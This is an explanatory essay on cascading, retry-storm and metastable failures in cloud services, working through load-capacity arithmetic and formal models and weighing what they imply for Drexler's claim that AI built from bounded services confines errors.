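# Cascading, retry-storm and metastable failures in cloud services, and what they imply for AI built from bounded services

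## Cloud services, how they fail together, and the claim about bounded AI services

Cloud computing is the supply of computing power over the internet from large data centres, which a few companies own and many others rent. Engineers usually divide the software that runs there into *services*, or microservices, which are separately run programs that each do one narrow job and that other programs call over a network. A service's *interface* is the set of requests it accepts and the form of its answers. The service's engineers can rewrite everything behind the interface without telling anyone else, as long as the answers keep their form. Dividing software this way lets hundreds of people work on one product without getting in each other's way, and it lets an operator add machines only to the busy part of a system.

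Services also fail together. Some of the worst outages in large cloud systems start with a small disturbance, then spread or continue for hours after it ends, even though every service involved is working as designed. The services overload one another through repeated requests, traffic that moves from broken machines to working ones, or a component they all rely on.

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI can and should take the form of many services with limited tasks, and that a single general agent is unnecessary. A *bounded AI service* is an AI system with a defined task and limited resources and time, which people or programs call as a component. This design is attractive partly because dividing a system seems to confine errors and make the whole easier to predict. Cloud operators have run systems divided in this way for years, and their outages are evidence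 about whether division has these effects.

### One purchase, six services

Suppose a customer buys a kettle from an online shop. The browser's request first reaches a *load balancer*, a program that spreads requests over many identical copies of a service. The load balancer passes the request to one copy of the storefront service, which assembles the page. The storefront calls an accounts service to identify the customer, a catalogue service for the description and price, and a stock service to check whether the warehouse has a kettle. When the customer presses "buy", the storefront calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which contacts the bank.

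A service's *dependencies* are the other services it must reach in order to work. Payment is a dependency of the order service and, indirectly, of the storefront, whose engineers may never have looked at the payment service. Six services already have a fair number of these indirect dependencies, and a large company runs far more services.

Fetching a price from the database is slow, so the catalogue service keeps recent answers in a *cache*, a store of copies in fast memory. The cache handles nearly all price requests, so the shop buys a database just big enough for the rest. This saves money and usually causes no problems.

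Requests that arrive faster than a service can handle them wait in a *queue*. The caller cannot tell a slow service from a dead one, so its engineers set a *timeout*, the time after which it stops waiting and treats the request as failed. The caller then usually sends a *retry*, a repeat of the request that failed or timed out. Under normal conditions, retries help, since many network failures last a fraction of a second and the second attempt may well reach a healthy copy of the service. *Backoff* means waiting longer before each further retry. A *circuit breaker* is a switch in the caller that stops all calls to a dependency after repeated failures and occasionally lets a trial request through to check whether the dependency has recovered.

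The *control plane* configures, places and tracks the machines doing the work, and customers never interact with it directly. It starts extra copies of the storefront on a busy afternoon, sends the load balancer updates on which copies are healthy, and distributes new settings. The control plane also consists of services with their own queues and timeouts, and all six of the shop's services depend on it.

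### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a payment service can complete 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. It stalls for a little under four seconds, and 300 requests pile up. When it resumes, a new request has to wait three seconds for its turn. If the order service calling it times out after two seconds, every answer now arrives after the order service has stopped waiting. The payment service is running at full capacity, but its *goodput*, the rate at which it completes useful work, is zero. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes this condition more generally in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* as "Up, but down. Working, but broken."

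If the callers drop their failed requests, the queue shrinks by 20 requests a second. New requests get timely answers again after five seconds, and the queue is empty after fifteen. This is *ordinary overload*, in which a temporary excess of work degrades the service for a while and the service then recovers without anyone's help.

If the order service retries each request that times out, 80 requests a second can become 160. That is more than the payment service can complete, so the queue grows, more requests time out, and more retries follow. Customers are buying no more kettles than they were a minute earlier, so the extra requests come from the system itself. A *retry storm* is an overload in which repeated requests make up so much of the load that they cause more failures and more repeats.

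A *cascading failure* spreads because each part that fails adds load to the others or withdraws support from them. If four copies of a catalogue service are each working at 80 per cent of capacity and one crashes, the load balancer shares its traffic among the other three, as it should, raising the load on each to about 107 per cent of capacity. They slow down, and the load balancer marks one of them as unhealthy and takes it out of use, which raises the load on the last two to 160 per cent. So far the failure has spread by adding load. Once the whole catalogue service is down, the failure spreads by withdrawing support, because the storefront can no longer build its pages, and a customer who only wanted to check the delivery date of an earlier order gets an error.

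The remaining kind is the *metastable failure*, named in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). It persists after the event that started it, the *trigger*, has ended. The trigger might be a load spike or the loss of some machines. A feedback loop, the *sustaining effect*, then keeps the system down. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes metastable failure from ordinary overload by whether throughput recovers when the shock ends. In a metastable failure, it stays low.

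This can happen without a single retry. Suppose an operator restarts the machines that hold the shop's cache, and they come back empty. Every price request now goes through to the database, which the shop bought to serve only a small fraction of them. The database becomes so slow that lookups time out, and if the catalogue service discards late answers, nothing goes into the cache. The empty cache then keeps the database overloaded long after the restart has finished, even though no component is broken and the number of customers hasn't changed.

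The shop was already in a *vulnerable state* yesterday, meaning that it ran normally but at a load high enough that a trigger could start a metastable failure. Ordinary measurements do not distinguish this state from health, and they can even improve when engineers make it worse. In Brooker's example, a team adds more retries, sees its daily error rate fall and concludes that the system has improved, although the same change can turn a brief fault into a lasting retry storm. In a passage that Brooker quotes, Bronson and colleagues say that the root cause of metastable failures is often a feature added to improve efficiency or reliability. They name retries, caching, slow error handling and the behaviour of load-balancing algorithms. Brooker's one complaint is that they overstate the novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about such problems.

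The four terms overlap, and one outage can easily fit three of them. "Cascading" describes how far a failure travels and by what route, while "retry storm" describes what the load is made of. A failure is metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone, and only this separates it from ordinary overload. The retry storm at the payment service is metastable if it continues after the stall has passed, but it may die out if the order service allows only one retry and traffic is light. The collapse of the catalogue copies is a cascade whether or not it is metastable. It is metastable if each copy, on restarting alone, receives the whole shop's traffic and fails again, but the collapse ends if the operator can bring up all four copies at once.

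A service needs what Brooker calls an external kick to get out of a metastable state. The traditional kick is turning everything off and on again. Another is *load shedding*, which means deliberately refusing some requests so that the service can answer the rest. Afterwards the operator may publish a *post-mortem*, a written account of the outage, its causes and its repair. Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from post-mortems. These explain failures after the fact, but Bronson and colleagues found metastable failures "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict".

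### What Drexler claims

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, as a series of documents that circulated among AI safety researchers between 2016 and 2018. He argued against picturing advanced AI as a single superintelligent agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. He proposed instead "comprehensive AI services", a growing pool of systems that perform tasks for clients, including developing new services. His argument is mainly about agents and their goals, with reliability as a supporting consideration.

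He does, however, make the comparison with cloud software himself. He calls modern software services "a model for how complex information services emerge and evolve", and he expects an AI service to be a client as well as a server, calling on narrower services to do its job. He credits modularity, encapsulation and client/server architecture with supporting good design and "overall robustness". Since he draws encouragement from software engineering practice, its failures are also relevant to his argument.

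In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global conference talk, Drexler described services as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His standard example is machine translation, where the system takes in text, returns a translation and then stops. It may need enormous knowledge of the world to translate well, but the task gives it no reason to act in that world. Drexler also argues, against a common worry about powerful optimisation, that if developers train a system for a limited task and penalise side effects and the use of computing resources, optimising harder removes abilities the task does not need, much as the design of a racing car leaves no room for forty passengers.

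He also argues that restrictions at one component's boundary carry through to whatever it communicates with, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. The argument is sound, since information that never enters a chain of components cannot come out at the other end unless the components infer it. Limits on load do not combine this way. Each caller of the payment service is limited to three retries, but if all their requests fail at once, total traffic can reach four times its usual level without any caller exceeding its limit. The load on the payment service depends on how many callers reach their limits together, which no single caller's limit controls.

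Drexler's claims about modularity and testing are comparative throughout. He writes that modular architectures make systems "more understandable and predictable", and that products with a stable form and a specific purpose "lend themselves" to extensive testing before release. Developers can reuse well-tested components and can examine a component apart from the system it will work in. He lists testing of the whole system alongside testing of components among the advantages of a structured design, so he does not suggest that testing components is enough by itself. He mentions in passing fault isolation, the property closest to a cloud operator's concerns, as one consideration in deciding how tightly engineers should integrate the parts of a design system.

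Drexler expects "unintended, perverse interactions" among some sets of services to be routine. He concedes that stable, optimised components may, in some configurations, produce unexpected kinds of harmful behaviour, and that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees" good outcomes. He asks for further study of the conditions under which coupled services might come to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He argues, however, that avoiding bad interactions among stable components should be easier than confining a self-modifying superintelligence that may be working against the people confining it. He also expects developers to encounter these interactions early, study them, and avoid the architectures that produce them.

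Drexler's later writing keeps the structure but revises some of what he expected to fill it. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, he assigns planning, criticism, action and monitoring to separate AI systems and gives each task a budget and a schedule. He comes closest to a claim about containment when he writes that separate roles and small steps can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective "and failures less catastrophic". He also cautions that the architecture describes roles, and that one large model could in principle fill any or all of them. If one model fills them all, every role shares a dependency on that model.

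Four years after the 2019 text, Drexler acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas large language models had shown that a single general technology could supply services such as translation, programming and medical answers. (*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes the same point as a criticism.) He still thought that developers would adapt general models to focused roles, and he judged the risks of the services model "more concrete and urgent" than before. He also observed that pressure to economise makes each model smaller and more efficient, but that greater capability tends to increase demand, and with it the number of running instances, the resources they consume and the unintended consequences. The number of calls to a service may therefore be unpredictable even if the service itself is strictly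 bounded.

Drexler's outlook has not changed much since. In the 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he describes AI systems that coordinate more specialised ones, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he envisions structured workflows where others expect autonomous agents.

### Three propositions

"More predictable" and "less catastrophic" are hard to test against a record of outages, because almost any record is compatible with them. The following propositions are more precise than the passages quoted above, and Drexler should not be held to them. They state what would have to be true, or nearly true, for dividing a system into services to provide the safety people hope for.

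*Containment* is the claim that a service's error affects only that service and its direct callers. If the payment service breaks, for example, the order service should be able to return an ordinary answer ("payment is unavailable, try again later") for the storefront to display, and the error goes no further. Containment has failed if all the storefront's copies are stuck waiting on orders that never complete, so that even people who are only browsing cannot load a page. An account of which services went down, in what order and why, is usually enough to show whether containment held.

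*Predictability* is the claim that testing the parts and their interfaces predicts how the whole system behaves. This definition deliberately excludes the whole-system tests that Drexler recommends, because modularity saves less effort than expected if those tests are indispensable. Components are easy to test one at a time, but rehearsing a realistic accident in the entire shop, at full load and with realistic customers, is laborious and somewhat dangerous. The empty-cache failure suggests that such rehearsals may be needed. The cache returns what it holds, the database reaches its rated speed, and the catalogue service respects its timeout, so all three would pass their tests. The weakness is in the ratio between the traffic the cache absorbs and the traffic the database can handle, which is not a property of any single component.

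Drexler argues that developers will have had warnings of large failures, because smaller failures of the same kind usually come first, as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as outliers that nothing in the past points to. Both can be true, because Drexler is writing about successive generations of a technology and Bronson's group about failures as operators meet them. An industry may know a pattern of failure well while the next operator to suffer it is taken by surprise.

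*Recoverability* is the proposition that removing the fault restores the system. Here "fault" has to mean the trigger, which is whatever an operator would find and fix, such as a crashed machine, a bad setting or a spike in demand. In another passage that Brooker quotes, Bronson's group counts the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause of a metastable failure. That is good advice for engineers, because if they fix only one trigger, another will cause the same failure. But if the loop counts as the fault, removing the fault always restores the system, and the proposition is empty. If the trigger is the fault, every metastable failure is a counterexample by definition, and the remaining questions are how often such failures occur, at what loads, and what it takes to end them.

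The propositions can fail separately, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others. A metastable failure may stay within one service and its callers, which is consistent with containment but refutes recoverability. A cascade may spread through an entire company exactly as expected from a test, then end as soon as someone replaces the broken machine, which refutes containment but not recoverability. A single counterexample also does not refute Drexler's own position, because he compares a system of services with an opaque agent that does everything. A divided system might let errors spread between services fairly often and still be the better of the two.

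## The arithmetic of a retry storm

Bronson and colleagues blame metastable failures on a feedback loop. Whether that loop can keep a system down depends largely on how much work it adds and how much spare capacity the system has. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) model this in terms of load and capacity. Their slides for the paper open with an example small enough to work through by hand.

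### Twenty seconds of interference

A service can complete 1,000 requests a second, and its callers send 700. A background task starts competing for the same machines, and capacity falls to 600. Callers begin to retry, which pushes the load to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because the load is still 1,400.

The slides give only these rates. To see where the 1,400 could come from, suppose that callers time out after two seconds and retry once, and that the service processes its queue in order, including requests whose callers have given up. During the interference the queue grows by 100 requests a second. After twelve seconds it holds 1,200, which is two seconds' work at the reduced rate, so every later request will be answered too late for as long as the interference lasts. At fourteen seconds the first of these callers time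 out and retry. Each request now reaches the service twice, which makes 1,400 a second, and the queue grows by 800 a second instead of 100. By the twentieth second it holds 6,200 requests.

If an engineer stops the background task at this point, the only original fault is fixed and the service speeds up to 1,000 requests a second. But a new request has 6,200 others ahead of it, so it waits more than six seconds. Its caller gives up after two seconds and retries, so every response comes too late and arrivals stay at 1,400 a second. The queue keeps growing, now by 400 requests a second.

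If the engineer had stopped the task after ten seconds, the queue would have held 1,000 requests, a one-second wait at full capacity. No caller would have timed out, and the queue would have emptied in a little over three seconds. At the same load, letting the fault run ten seconds longer turns a brief slowdown into an outage that does not end on its own.

In ordinary conditions, perhaps one request in a hundred fails by chance, and a single retry cuts failures to one in ten thousand while adding only 1% to the load. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because the caller takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does no harm while failures are rare or brief, but when requests fail because the server is overloaded, it has no spare time for retries.

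In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) tested several retry policies on Amazon's cloud at 150 to 200% of normal load, while the database behind the service was still adding capacity. Under Amazon's older "legacy" policy, the system made about two retries per request and rejected 19.8% of requests. Under their own controller, which switches retries off during long overloads, the system made almost no retries and rejected 18.8%. The legacy policy used about ten times as many billed resources as the controller, so the application's owner would have paid for many retries that did not reduce rejections.

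### The safe load

Huang and colleagues measure load and capacity in the same unit, work per second, so a request that takes twice as much work counts twice. In their model, a trigger can increase load (their example is a celebrity posting a picture of a new baby) or reduce capacity, as when a rack of machines fails or someone releases inefficient code. Triggers overload the service only if their total effect uses up its spare capacity. The service in the example had 300 requests a second to spare, and the interference took away 400. If it had taken away 250, the service would not have been overloaded, even after a week.

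The sustaining effect can also act on either load or capacity. *Workload amplification* multiplies the load, either by adding requests, as retries do, or by making each request take more work, as when a service writes long log entries about every failure. *Capacity degradation* reduces the capacity. A common cause is garbage collection, in which a running program clears out memory it no longer needs. A service with a long queue has more in memory, so it spends more time on garbage collection and less on requests, and the queue gets longer. A load spike can start this loop, just as lost capacity started the retries in the example. One outage can involve both workload amplification and capacity degradation.

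The model yields a load below which no trigger can cause a metastable failure. Call the normal load *L* and the normal capacity *C*. Let *a* be the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load, and *d* the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Once the trigger has gone, the load is at most *L* × *a* and the capacity is at least *C* ÷ *d*. The system is sure to recover if even the worst load is smaller than the worst capacity:

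*L* × *a* < *C* ÷ *d*, or equivalently *L* < *C* ÷ (*a* × *d*).

The safe load is therefore the normal capacity divided by the product of the two maximum amplification factors, and a system running above it is vulnerable. In the example, one retry per request gives *a* = 2. Nothing reduces capacity after the interference ends, so *d* = 1, and the safe load is 500. The service was running at 700, so it was vulnerable.

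If callers may retry twice, each request can arrive three times, so only loads below a third of capacity are safe. If garbage collection can also halve the service's capacity, the limit drops to a sixth. If callers can retry without limit, no load is safe, because there is no maximum number of times each request can arrive.

The formula guarantees safety below a certain load, but Huang and colleagues do not assume that their bounds are tight, and a system well above that load may survive most of its triggers. Its survival then depends on how far the amplification gets before the trigger ends. A service with a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 700 can absorb amplification by a factor of up to 1.43, so repairing the trigger before amplification reaches that factor is enough to prevent a collapse.

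Huang and colleagues also derive a test that engineers could apply during an outage, by comparing the current overload with the capacity that removing the trigger would restore. Ten seconds into the interference, load exceeds capacity by 100, and removing the trigger would restore 400, so the service would recover. By the twentieth second the excess is 800, and restoring 400 would no longer be enough.

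The formula helps explain why tests of the parts may not predict the behaviour of the whole. An engineer can measure *C* by testing the service alone, but *a* depends on the callers' retry settings, which their teams can change at any time without touching the interface. A service can therefore leave its safe range even though its own code, machines and customers haven't changed.

### Retries at every layer

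Callers usually have callers of their own, so retries multiply from layer to layer. In the Amazon Builders' Library example, a customer's request passes through five layers of services to a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts. When the database starts to fail, the lowest layer tries three times and then reports a failure to the layer above. That layer also makes three attempts, each of which causes three database queries, for a total of nine. The next three layers raise the total to 27, 81 and finally 243 queries for one customer's request. If each layer made three retries after its first attempt, the total would be 1,024. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes a shorter chain in which three layers with three retries each turn one user's action into 64 attempts on the database.

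Each service in these chains has a modest retry limit, but the limits multiply. Taken literally, a factor of 243 puts the safe load at 0.4% of the database's capacity, and no business would run a database at so low a load.

Real chains probably fall well short of the full product. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, point out that callers retry only what fails. If a share *p* of attempts fails and callers may retry three times, a layer multiplies its load by 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³. That is 1.875 when half of attempts fail and 4 when all do. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services at half load, with three retries at each step and 60% of requests failing in the three lowest services. Multiplying the formula's results for those three services gives a factor of 10.3, but the simulation produced 1.34. The simulated queues were finite, so services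 refused requests once their queues were full. Backoff also spread the retries over time, and the runs were too short to reach the steady state that the formula assumes.

The product is thus an upper limit, and 243 overstates the expected load. The smaller amplification still reduced the share of requests that succeeded, from 55.4% without retries to 41.5% with them in the same scenario. The retries competed with new requests for places in the queue, and many of the retries had little chance of succeeding.

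Mehan and Saluja also searched 200 popular open-source Python projects for retry code, and their tool found it in 23. Where the code set a maximum number of retries, that maximum was above five in 44% of cases. These proportions are rough because the sample is small and the tool missed a good deal of retry code, but none of the 23 projects coordinated retries across a service boundary.

### Lost caches and lost servers

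A limit on retries would not have saved the kettle shop from its empty cache. Huang and colleagues give figures for a similar case, in which a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, so the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle, and the cache cannot refill.

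In the model, normal capacity is 3,000 and losing the cache divides it by ten, so the safe load is 300. This is the same load the database could serve without a cache. All the additional traffic the cache makes possible is therefore in the vulnerable range.

Losing only part of the cache can overload the database. At 2,400 requests a second, 240 normally reach the database, and it becomes overloaded once the hit rate, the share of requests the cache answers, falls below 87.5%. Raising the hit rate to 99% would let the same database support 30,000 requests a second, but losing the cache would then multiply the database's load by 100. Brooker (2022) describes a table of internal records in DynamoDB, one of Amazon's database services, that normally handled 0.25% of requests because caches answered the rest. Without the caches, the table's traffic could have risen 400-fold.

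Brooker (2021) describes the full cache and the empty one as two stable loops. Google distinguishes a *latency cache*, which only makes answers faster, from a *capacity cache*, without which the service cannot carry its normal load. The same cache in front of the 300-request-per-second database is a latency cache when traffic is 250 requests a second and a capacity cache when it is 350. Traffic growth alone can turn the first into the second, without any code change or decision.

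Similar arithmetic applies to servers that take over one another's work, as the shop's catalogue copies did. Google's chapter describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Suppose it has ten servers, each of which crashes above 1,100 requests a second. At a load of 10,000, each server gets 1,000. If one fails for any reason, the other nine get 1,111 each, which is slightly over their limit. When the next one crashes, the remaining eight get 1,250 each, then seven get 1,429, and so on until the last server receives all 10,000.

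Restarting the servers one at a time doesn't help, because each comes back to the full load. Lowering demand to 9,000 requests a second, which the service handled easily the day before, "will almost certainly not stop the crashes", according to the chapter. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the others can return and stay up. The service begins to fail at 11,000 and recovers at about 1,000, so at any load in between, its condition depends on its recent history.

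Spare capacity helps against this. A group of *N* servers can lose *k* of them and carry on if it normally runs at no more than (*N* − *k*) ÷ *N* of its capacity. For ten servers and one loss that is 90%, and the service above was running at 91%, just over that limit. The example in Google's chapter allows for two losses. If a cluster of machines breaks down at 5,000 requests a second and the peak load is 19,000, four clusters can handle the load, and the operator runs six so that two can fail. At peak, each of the six runs at 63% of its limit, and if two fail, the remaining four get 4,750 requests a second each. This doesn't protect against a faulty update that reaches all six together, and Google warns that when major parts of the infrastructure are lost, no amount of capacity planning may be enough.

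### Why operators accept the risk

To stay below the safe load, the operator with the cache would have to turn away nine requests in ten or buy ten times as much database capacity. If callers may retry twice, a service that receives 700 requests a second needs a capacity above 2,100, although 800 would be enough on an ordinary day. The other 1,300 would sit idle, perhaps for years, until a large enough trigger occurred.

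*Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports what such a reserve cost one company. Uber runs its services in two regions, and it used to give each region enough machines to carry all of its worldwide traffic. This left half the fleet idle, and processors were busy only about 20% of the time. In four years of records, emergencies large enough to need the full reserve averaged less than 20 hours a year. Uber then cut its provision from 2 times normal need to 1.3 times, which removed more than one million of about four million processor cores. To make this safe, it arranged for less important services to shut down in a major emergency and return within the hour. Uber held the reserve in case it lost a region, but idle machines held for retry storms would cost the same.

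Huang and colleagues think operators choose the vulnerable state all the time because it is far more efficient, and that in a large system the choice of how vulnerable to be is "a best guess". Nobody can work out how much protection a given margin will give if messages grow longer or a dependency slows down. The choice also tends to drift towards greater vulnerability. Brooker cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who held that economic and workload pressures push systems towards the edge of acceptable performance. Each machine a team removes lowers the monthly bill, which doesn't account for the small increase in risk.

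### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the queue, which caused most of the damage in the opening example. If the interference had ended half a second after the first retries, load would have stood at 1,400 against a restored capacity of 1,000, and the service would have counted as lost under the test that Huang and colleagues propose. But the queue would have held only 1,800 requests, less than two seconds' work at full capacity. New requests would have received answers in time, so the retries would have stopped and the service would have recovered.

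The model also leaves out how much work the service wastes. If the service in the example could refuse excess requests instantly and without using any resources, a load of 1,400 would not last once capacity returned. The service would accept 1,000 requests and refuse 400, about 200 of them first attempts. Those 200 would return as retries in the next round and, with 700 new requests, make 900, which the service can handle. Google likewise says that whether a backend recovers after demand has fallen depends on the resources it uses to return a failure. Two services can therefore have the same load, capacity and retry limit, yet only one of them stays overloaded.

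Real requests also arrive at random. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that completes 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and up to three retries. They raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to normal. Such a state is not strictly permanent when arrivals are random, because a quiet spell can eventually let the queue drain, so the useful measure is the expected time to recovery. The metastable state depends on retries, since a simple queue without them either drains or keeps growing. The safe load was cautious in this simulation, since the formula guarantees recovery with three retries only below 2.5 requests a second, but the server recovered quickly when Alvaro and colleagues cut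 the load to 8.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object that the model describes symptoms and leaves out the cause. In their small example, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30, and callers retry every four steps without limit. After a large enough surge the server never recovers, partly because it uses capacity on repeats of requests it has already served. Retries therefore raise the load and reduce useful capacity at the same time, so the two amplification factors that Huang and colleagues define separately are part of one process here. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that the failure can disappear if the server handles original requests before retries. The system can then run safely at 86% of capacity, although by the formula no load is safe when retries are unlimited.

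Some reported metastable failures do not look like overload. On a large commercial gaming platform, the number of active servers kept oscillating under one cluster manager, the program that sets how many should run. An alert based on a load threshold would not detect this oscillation.

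## What can be proved about systems made of stable parts

A theory that compares load with capacity does not easily explain the cluster manager that kept switching servers on and off. A general theory needs a definition of metastability that does not mention overload, and Haeberlen defines it by comparing two copies of a system. One copy starts fresh, with empty queues, and the other starts in the state left by some finite disturbance. The disturbed state is metastable if both copies can receive the same input from then on and still produce outputs that differ infinitely often.

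To prove things about such states, Haeberlen reduces a system to the flow of work through it. Requests are tokens with no content that arrive in rounds, wait in queues, compete for capacity and sometimes produce copies.

### Ten requests that never drain

The simplest example is a retry system. Its server handles up to three requests per round, and its queue holds at most ten. When more than four requests are waiting, the system resends one copy for each request above four, up to three copies per round, and the copies join the queue a round later. If *w* requests are waiting and *r* copies are on their way, the next round has

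waiting = new requests + max(0, *w* − 3) + *r*, up to a limit of 10

copies = max(0, *w* − 4), up to a limit of 3.

The table follows two spikes of demand, after which no customer sends anything.

| Round | Spike of 8: waiting | Spike of 8: copies | Spike of 10: waiting | Spike of 10: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
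| 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

After the spike of 8, the system resends a total of five requests and then goes idle. After the spike of 10, seven requests are waiting in the second round. The server handles three of them, three copies arrive, and seven are waiting again. Seven is three above the threshold, so the system sends three more copies. Every later round is the same, and the server works at full capacity forever, even with no new customer requests. A spike of 9 drains by the seventh round, so one extra request is enough to make the delay permanent.

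Haeberlen calls this state *strongly metastable*, because no later input can undo it. It persists even without customers, so turning them away does not help, and an operator would have to empty the queue or stop the resending. The right input can end a *weakly metastable* state. Suppose the same system alternates between receiving four requests in one round and none in the next. If it starts empty, the queue never exceeds four and the system never resends anything. If four requests are already waiting when the pattern begins, the queue reaches five and the system resends one request in every second round for as long as the pattern lasts. Three rounds without customers clear the queue and end the resending.

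### A loop is necessary but not enough

Bronson's group had suggested that metastability requires a feedback loop. This is a theorem in Haeberlen's model, where any system with a metastable state contains at least one quantity that depends, directly or through other quantities, on its own earlier value.

The proof assumes the opposite, that no quantity depends on its own past. One can then take the equation for the output and repeatedly replace each quantity in it with that quantity's own equation. Without loops, this ends after finitely many replacements and leaves only past inputs. The output therefore depends only on the last *k* inputs, for some number *k*. If the fresh copy and the disturbed copy now receive the same input, their last *k* inputs match after *k* rounds, so their outputs agree from then on. A metastable state requires the outputs to differ infinitely often, so the system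 has none.

A system can contain a loop without having metastable states. Without the resending, the example is an ordinary queue, which has a loop because its length in each round depends on its length in the round before. It has no metastable states, because a copy that starts with seven requests waiting has at most seven extra requests to complete, so its output can differ from the other copy's only a limited number of times.

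Nearly every real system has queues and therefore loops, so the theorem alone proves very few designs safe. Haeberlen adds a procedure that decides the question for any system in the model. For each state the system can reach, it runs a disturbed copy and a fresh copy side by side and searches for a repeating input under which the two are never in the same state and their outputs keep differing. The search always ends because the number of states is finite. The retry system has at most 176 states, which makes about 31,000 pairs. Ten queues with room for 1,000 requests each have about 10³⁰ states, and Haeberlen says a practical method would have to go far beyond these "toy examples".

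The model also allows failures that a load test would probably miss. One system fails only after a round with exactly five requests and a round with exactly four occur consecutively in a particular order, and much larger spikes do not harm it. Haeberlen constructed this system to show what is possible, but the triggers in published cases tend to be single spikes. After one large input, another constructed system adds a burst to its output every second round forever. Haeberlen reports having seen such oscillations in working data centres.

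### Guarantees with an "if"

Farahbakhsh and colleagues ask which loops are dangerous. Their running example is the small one from the previous section, in which a server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. A component called the retrier represents all the callers. It forwards customers' requests, keeps a list of those still unanswered, and resends each one every four steps.

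A *potential function* measures how far a component is from a healthy state. It is zero in the good states and positive in all others, and the component's own actions never increase it. The server's potential is the number of queued requests beyond the 35 it can clear in one step. Total queue length would not work as the potential, because new requests always arrive and the queue never stays empty. The retrier's potential is the number of unanswered requests above 20, the backlog that spare capacity of five requests per step can clear within one timeout.

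A component is *stabilizing* if there is some condition on its surroundings under which its potential falls to zero and stays there for as long as the condition holds. The server settles if it receives fewer than 35 requests and retries per step in total. The retrier settles if useful answers arrive faster than new requests. Components are *compatible* if, in some outside environment, each one settles once the components that send to it have settled. This excludes designs that could never work. The server and the retrier are compatible, because if customers stop sending requests, the server works through its queue and its answers clear the retrier's list. (Haeberlen's system would stay busy even then, because its resending depends only on the length of the queue and no answer cancels a retry.)

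None of this guarantees that the whole system will settle. After a large shock, no component has settled yet, so the conditions that each component's guarantee depends on may all be false at once. For example, the server can't settle until the retries subside, and they subside only when the server answers enough original requests.

In *Metastability as a failed conditional discharge of rely-guarantee composition* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas models a similar server and retrier in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check them. The server handles three requests per round, at most two new ones arrive, and requests time out after two rounds, so a backlog above six leads to timeouts. The retrier is guaranteed to send no retries if at most six original requests are queued. The server is guaranteed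 to keep a backlog of six or less from growing past six if retries stay within a stated limit. From a backlog of five, each guarantee makes the other's condition true, and the system recovers. From a backlog of 18, both guarantees are still true, but neither one's condition is met. The retrier sends six or seven retries per round, and only one of the three requests the server handles is useful.

A later post, Metadata's *In Search of a Compositional Theory of Self-Stabilization* (2026), gives figures that can be used to calculate how the two parts affect each other. The system is in balance with eight original requests and four duplicates in the queue. After one round, eleven twelfths of an extra original remains, as does five sixths of an extra duplicate, so either excess would fade on its own. But an extra original also adds seven twelfths of a duplicate, by causing retries and taking up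 the server's time, and an extra duplicate holds up a sixth of an original. With all four effects included, one extra original grows to about 1.2 originals and 1.8 duplicates in four rounds, and the excess keeps growing.

Control theory's *small-gain theorem* applies to loops like this. If one component multiplies a disturbance by *g*₁ and the other by *g*₂, the loop settles when *g*₁ × *g*₂ is below one. Such a rule would let engineers certify a whole system from one number per component. Demirbas could not apply it to the retry storm because the server's response is not proportional to the disturbance, the two kinds of queued request need separate numbers, and the rule does not account for a backlog from earlier rounds.

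### What pairwise checks can rule out

Farahbakhsh and colleagues assess the whole system differently. They call one component's action on another *destabilizing* if, in a compatible environment, it can raise the other's potential or leave a positive potential unchanged. A *metastable fault* is a cycle of components in which each has a destabilizing action on the next. The retrier and the server form such a cycle. The retrier can lengthen the server's queue, and the server can spend a step answering retries of requests it has already served, which doesn't shorten the retrier's list. A *metastable failure* is a run of the system in which the environment stays compatible but some component's potential is positive infinitely often. This definition covers oscillation as well as lasting overload.

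Their main theorem is that a system of compatible, stabilizing components can have a metastable failure only if it has a metastable fault. To see why, draw an arrow from one component to another wherever the first has a destabilizing action on the second. If the arrows form no cycle, at least one component has no arrow pointing to it. Every action by its neighbours then lowers its potential or keeps it at zero, so it settles. It then counts as part of the well-behaved surroundings of the remaining components. At least one of those has no arrow from the others, so it settles too, and the same step repeats until all have settled.

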